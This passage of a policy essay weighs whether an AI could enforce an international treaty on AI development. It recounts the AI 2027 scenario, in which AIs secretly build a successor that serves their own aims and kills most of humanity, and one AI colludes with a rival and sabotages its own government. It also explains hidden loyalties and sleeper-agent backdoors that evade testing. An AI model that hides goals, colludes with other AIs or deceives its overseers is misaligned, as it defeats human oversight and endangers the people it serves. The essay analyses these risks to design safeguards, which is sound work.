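The nine founders couldn't meet the last condition on their own, because China is not a member and the US supplies much of the power that the institution would need to back it. Their treaty AI would be secure only if the US ceded that power to it early on or if China joined.

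*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a treaty of this kind. In one of its two endings, the US and China end an arms race by replacing their AI systems with a single successor, Consensus-1. The two countries' AIs design it together to keep the peace, and both countries gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that can run nothing else. Both governments believe that neither side can break the treaty, but the AIs have built Consensus-1 to serve their own aims, and it goes on to kill most of humanity.

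The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it illustrates the plan's greatest weakness. The founders couldn't take power back from the treaty AI once they had given it, so they would have to check the AI first.

### Hidden loyalties

The leading party would be the best qualified to build the treaty AI and would also have the most to gain from corrupting it. Forethought describes how an AI with a secret loyalty might behave correctly in every test and serve its hidden master only when the opportunity comes. If it helps build the next generation of AI, it can pass the loyalty on. Researchers have built small "sleeper agents" to demonstrate that an AI can hide its goals in this way. Forethought expects detection to be very hard when the developer is technologically well ahead of whoever is checking. In a shared project, the co-keyholders would be the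 ones checking.

Testing the AI's behaviour would probably not be enough. Suppose the loyalty takes effect only when the AI reads a certain sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 1.6 × 10^28 such sequences, so testers who tried a billion every second would need about 500 billion years to try them all.

Instead, the founders could look for evidence of how the loyalty got there. Forethought recommends examining the model itself, its training data and the code that trained it. If all nine founders watched the training from the start and kept their own copies of the data, the US would have to hide any tampering in files that eight other governments could search for as long as they liked. Some of them might still miss a deception by a far more capable AI, but they would be in a better position than if they received a finished model and had a week to test it.

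There could also be two treaty AIs, one built by the US and one by the other founders, with neither able to act alone. A loyalty hidden in the American AI could then stop the treaty from working, but couldn't make the treaty serve the US. FlexHEG's designers suggested a similar pairing for the processors that check an AI chip's work. But the more capable AI might deceive the other or win it over. This happens in the other ending of *AI 2027*, where the Chinese AI secretly sides with the American one during treaty talks in return for resources in space, and later sabotages its own government.

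The founders could also give the job to something much simpler than an advanced AI. A small program that counts signatures and stops the chips when there are too few can be mathematically proven correct, and nobody can hide a loyalty in a few thousand lines of code that eight governments have verified. But the program can't interpret its rules, so it will keep enforcing a cap of 10^27 operations even when a far smaller run can produce the same model. An advanced AI could adapt to that change, but the founders couldn't check it in the same way.

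### Making a mistake permanent

An incorruptible treaty AI would follow a bad agreement as reliably as a good one, because error correction keeps copies of the text accurate without improving its terms.

MacAskill's draft treaty has a mistake of this kind, because its amendment clause omits the count of founding members that the body of his note requires. If the founders had handed the text to a treaty AI that no human could correct, an AI that followed the wording would let two-thirds of the votes change the rules, and the US might hold nearly all of those votes. To follow what the drafters intended instead, the AI would have to decide whether the clause or the body of the note expressed their intent.

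The founders might also make larger mistakes, such as leaving out countries that ought to have had a say or writing down views about AI systems' rights that later generations find appalling. People once wrote protections for slavery into constitutions, and later generations could remove them only because those constitutions had no perfect enforcer.

An expiry date would limit the damage, but the founders would have to decide what happens on that date. Suppose the treaty AI's authority runs for ten years. If the authority ends unless six founders renew it, the US and any three others can end it by doing nothing. If it continues unless six founders vote to stop it, the US needs five others to end it. The second rule protects the weaker members better, but it is more dangerous if the agreement turns out badly, because any four founders could keep it in force for ever.

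The founders could reduce this danger by binding as little as possible. The treaty AI might enforce only the rule that no member may decrypt, retrain or deploy the model unless six members consent, and leave everything else to ordinary votes. Later governments could then change their minds about what the model is for, though six of them could still agree to a terrible decision.

### How early each remedy has to start

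The three remedies have very different deadlines.

| Remedy | When it can start | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Now | Once the leading party has used a model that its partners can't match. Each new model sets a new deadline |
| Limiting | Once the parties agree on a measure and on inspectors | Once the lead is decisive, or the inspectors no longer understand the work |
| Binding | Once an AI exists that can enforce a treaty | Once the partners can no longer inspect that AI, or have nothing left to bargain with |

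Limits on the lead may be the most urgent of these proposals. Amodei believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. In the ceiling example, the partner needed two and a half years to catch up, so the founders would have to adopt the ceiling at least that long before they needed to be equals.

Sharing can do some good whenever it starts, but every gap in it is dangerous. Forethought wants its safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and says preparation must start today. By the same standard, the founders would need to share a model strong at hacking before the US could use it against their share stores. Judging by GPT-6 Astra, that moment is close or may already have passed for governments that have nobody monitoring their networks.

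A treaty AI can't be built until AI is far more capable than it is now, and the partners have to be able to inspect it then. Suppose it must be at level 60 to do its job, and a government can reliably inspect an AI up to 20 levels above its own best model. If the US reaches level 60 when its partners are at 45, they can check the treaty AI. If they are at 30, they have to take American engineers' word for it, and by then they may have no better alternative. Whether the founders ever get a treaty AI they can trust therefore depends on how far behind the partners are at that point, so sharing or limits would have to keep the gap small for years beforehand.
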